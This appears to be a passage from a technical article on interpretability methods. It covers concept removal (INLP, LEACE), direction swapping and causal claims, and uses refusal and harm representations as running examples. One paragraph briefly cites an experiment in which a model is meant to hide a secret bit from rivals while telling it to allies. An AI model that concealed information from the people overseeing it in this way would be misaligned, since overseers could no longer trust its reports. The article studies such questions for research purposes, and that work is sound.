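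They also removed part of speech from every layer of several language models, fitting each layer's removal after applying the earlier ones. LEACE raised a LLaMA model's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no visible effect. An older method, which also equalises the class averages but ignores correlations between entries, raised the loss to 3.24. In the largest Pythia model, LEACE raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20. A model that predicted tokens only from their overall frequency would score 2.66. Removing part of speech alone should not raise the loss above that, so even LEACE probably did other damage to the Pythia model.

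### Removal that harms a different property

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that using a probe to remove a concept can destroy features that the task needs. The proof assumes that some entries of the activation depend only on the concept and the rest only on the task, and that the concept's entries alone are enough to classify it perfectly. Even then, a maximum-margin probe for the concept may give weight to the task's entries. The probe's direction depends on the examples nearest the boundary, and if the task's entries also separate those examples correctly, giving those entries weight widens the margin.

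Suppose the activation is (m, p), where m is the task feature and p is the concept, and the probe's weights are (1, 2). Projecting out this direction changes the first entry from m to 0.8m − 0.4p, so a classifier that reads only that entry now depends on the concept it previously ignored. Further rounds of projection can only remove more information, and Kumar and colleagues prove that enough rounds can destroy all the information in the activations.

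To test this, they trained classifiers only on examples with one value of the concept, so that the concept could not help. As with tense, this doesn't guarantee that a classifier ignores the concept. They then applied INLP. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever the concept and the task label were correlated in the data used for removal, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. On two collections of tweets, accuracy fell below 60 per cent. Someone using amnesic probing would have concluded from these drops that the classifiers used the concept.

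Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. The researchers tested this in an artificial task where they could directly change the concept, sentence length. Task and concept labels agreed on 80 per cent of examples. When INLP had removed enough directions for the classifier's accuracy to begin falling, changing the length shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal. Removing random directions is a poor control for this error because random directions rarely line up with the task's features, whereas the probe's directions are partly aligned with them.

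LEACE doesn't rely on a series of probes, but correlated properties also cause trouble for it. In the two-property model, half the mean difference for harm is a + ρb. A linear map P that removes all linear information about harm must therefore satisfy P(a + ρb) = 0, so

Pa = −ρPb

If ρ is not zero, either Pb is zero and the map has removed weapons along with harm, or Pa is not zero and harm still moves the activations among requests that all mention a weapon. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result.

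With a = (2, 0), b = (1, 1) and ρ = 0.8, projecting out the mean difference turns a into (0.15, −0.53) and b into (−0.19, 0.66). Suppose the later layers have u = (0, 1), so that they respond to weapons and not to harm:

| Effect on the output | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Harm (u·a) | 0 | −0.53 |
| Weapons (u·b) | 1 | 0.66 |

The network didn't use harm, but "removing harm" changes its output and makes it depend on harm.

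He and colleagues found the same conflict in chest X-rays. They wanted to remove information about whether a patient had a chest tube while keeping the information needed to detect a collapsed lung. About 88 per cent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, and linear classifiers were worse at detecting a collapsed lung. A variant that removes only the differences between images with and without a tube within each diagnosis recovered most of this loss.

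In the two-property model, the variant removes a and not a + ρb, as required to test whether the network uses its representation of harm. A probe for harm would still beat chance afterwards by detecting mentions of weapons. A check that the removal worked should therefore test the probe using only requests that mention a weapon, or only requests that don't.

Checking that the information is gone matters most when trying to remove it doesn't change the network's behaviour. Jayabahu tried to remove a secret bit that a model was supposed to report to allies and hide from rivals. The bit could still be decoded almost perfectly at layer 24 afterwards, with scores of 0.91 to 1.00, so Jayabahu drew no conclusion about whether the model used it.

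### Backgrounds that a network can ignore

Fel and colleagues trained a network to stop using a property without removing it. They trained DINOv2, a vision transformer, to distinguish waterbirds from land birds on 2,066 images. Every waterbird appeared in front of water and every land bird in front of land, so the network could fit the labels using either the bird or the background. The test images showed both kinds of bird on both backgrounds. After ordinary training, accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 51.6 per cent.

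To find the background direction, they placed each of 64 other birds on both backgrounds and averaged the difference in activations. They then repeated the training with a penalty on how much the network's answer depended on this direction. Applying the penalty at a middle layer raised accuracy on the worst combination to between 86 and 94 per cent, depending on the form of the penalty. The original direction still detected the background in that layer with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The network had largely stopped using the background for its answer, although the background was as readable as before.

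Applying the penalties at the last layer gave 93 to 98 per cent accuracy on the worst combination. Three forms of the penalty left the background readable there, but with the most accurate ones, the accuracy of reading it from the original direction fell close to chance. Training a network not to use a property can therefore also change how the network encodes it.

Fel and colleagues also tried INLP, LEACE and projecting out the direction at the middle layer. After each of these, the original direction detected the background no better than chance, but a nonlinear probe could still detect it. After LEACE, the nonlinear probe had an AUROC above 0.98 at that layer, while a newly trained linear probe scored only 0.59. Linear probes could detect the background again within two layers.

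LEACE equalises the averages of the two classes, but their activations can still vary in different directions. Suppose one entry is always 0 for land, and equally often −1 and +1 for water. Both averages are zero, so a linear regression predicting the background gives the entry no weight, but its absolute value, which later layers can compute, identifies the background perfectly. A network whose behaviour stays the same after linear removal may therefore still be using the property nonlinearly. According to the paper, continuing to train with the removal in place, as in this experiment, can strengthen the nonlinear encoding. The effect may be weaker in a network that is no longer being trained.

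One can also estimate how much a network uses a direction from gradients, without removing anything. Wang and colleagues measured how much of the gradient of a language model's loss lay along a probe's directions, compared with random directions and with a probe for random labels. For part of speech, this measure peaked early in the training of a Pythia model and then fell, while the probe's selectivity generally rose. So the loss can become less sensitive to a probe's directions as the property becomes easier to read. But the measure depends on the choice of coordinates, because it uses dot products between gradients and probe weights.

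### Swapping a direction between two runs

Researchers can also replace a property's value instead of removing it. They run the network on two inputs, A and B, and transfer only the part of the activation along a direction v of length one:

h_A′ = h_A + [v·(h_B − h_A)]·v

If the network's answer to A then changes as it would if A had B's value of the property, this suggests that the network uses v to represent the property. Researchers can choose v in advance or search for it. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes using gradient descent to search for the directions whose swaps most often produce the expected answers.

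*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda, warns that such a swap can succeed through a pathway that is normally inactive. A small example shows how. Suppose the activation is h = (t, 0, t) and the later layers have u = (0, 2, 1), so the output is t:

- The first entry varies with the property, but the later layers ignore it.
- The second entry affects the output, but it is zero on every ordinary input.
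- The third entry varies with the property and affects the output, so it is the one the network uses.

Let t be −1 for input A and +1 for input B. Replacing A's component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 with B's changes A's activation from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1) and the output from −1 to +1. The new output matches B's, even though v's third entry is 0. The inputs differ along v because their first entries differ, and the swap writes part of that difference into the second entry, which affects the output.

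Swapping either of the first two entries alone has no effect, because the later layers ignore the first and the second is zero for both inputs. One way to check v is to remove the part that the later layers ignore. If v is a real pathway, swapping along the remaining part should still have the effect. Here, only the second entry remains, and the effect disappears. This check matters more for a direction found by gradient descent than for one chosen in advance, because the search can return any direction that produces the right answers.

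Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that Makelov et al.'s definition of an illusion can also cover intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov et al. trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov et al. also say that swapping directions is not unsuitable in principle. The example is enough to show that a successful swap can mislead, so the dispute is about how to define such illusions and how often they occur in real networks.

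### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, often called the rungs of a ladder. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to interpretability and argue that evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. For refusal, the rungs look like this:

| Rung | Question | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations predict refusal? | Probes, mean differences | Refusal is decodable at this layer |
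| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Removal, swapping, steering | This change affects refusal on prompts like those tested |
| Counterfactual | Would the model have refused this particular prompt if its activations had been different? | The same prompt, run with the change | This change would have made the model refuse this prompt |

If a written description predicts when a sparse autoencoder's latent is active, that is evidence of an association, which puts it on the first rung. Even so, people often take the description to identify the concept that the latent represents.

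An intervention supports a claim about the change the experimenter actually made. Kumar and colleagues' classifiers got worse when INLP altered their activations, but describing that alteration as removing the concept would be a mistake.

Joshi and colleagues are too pessimistic in calling claims on the third rung largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, because some can be tested directly. A patient can't both take and not take a drug on the same morning, but we can run a network again on the same prompt, with the same random seed and one vector added. This shows whether the model would have refused with that vector, though only for that prompt. It is much harder to find out whether the model would have refused if it had represented the request as harmful, because we would have to know which change to the activations corresponds to harm and nothing else.
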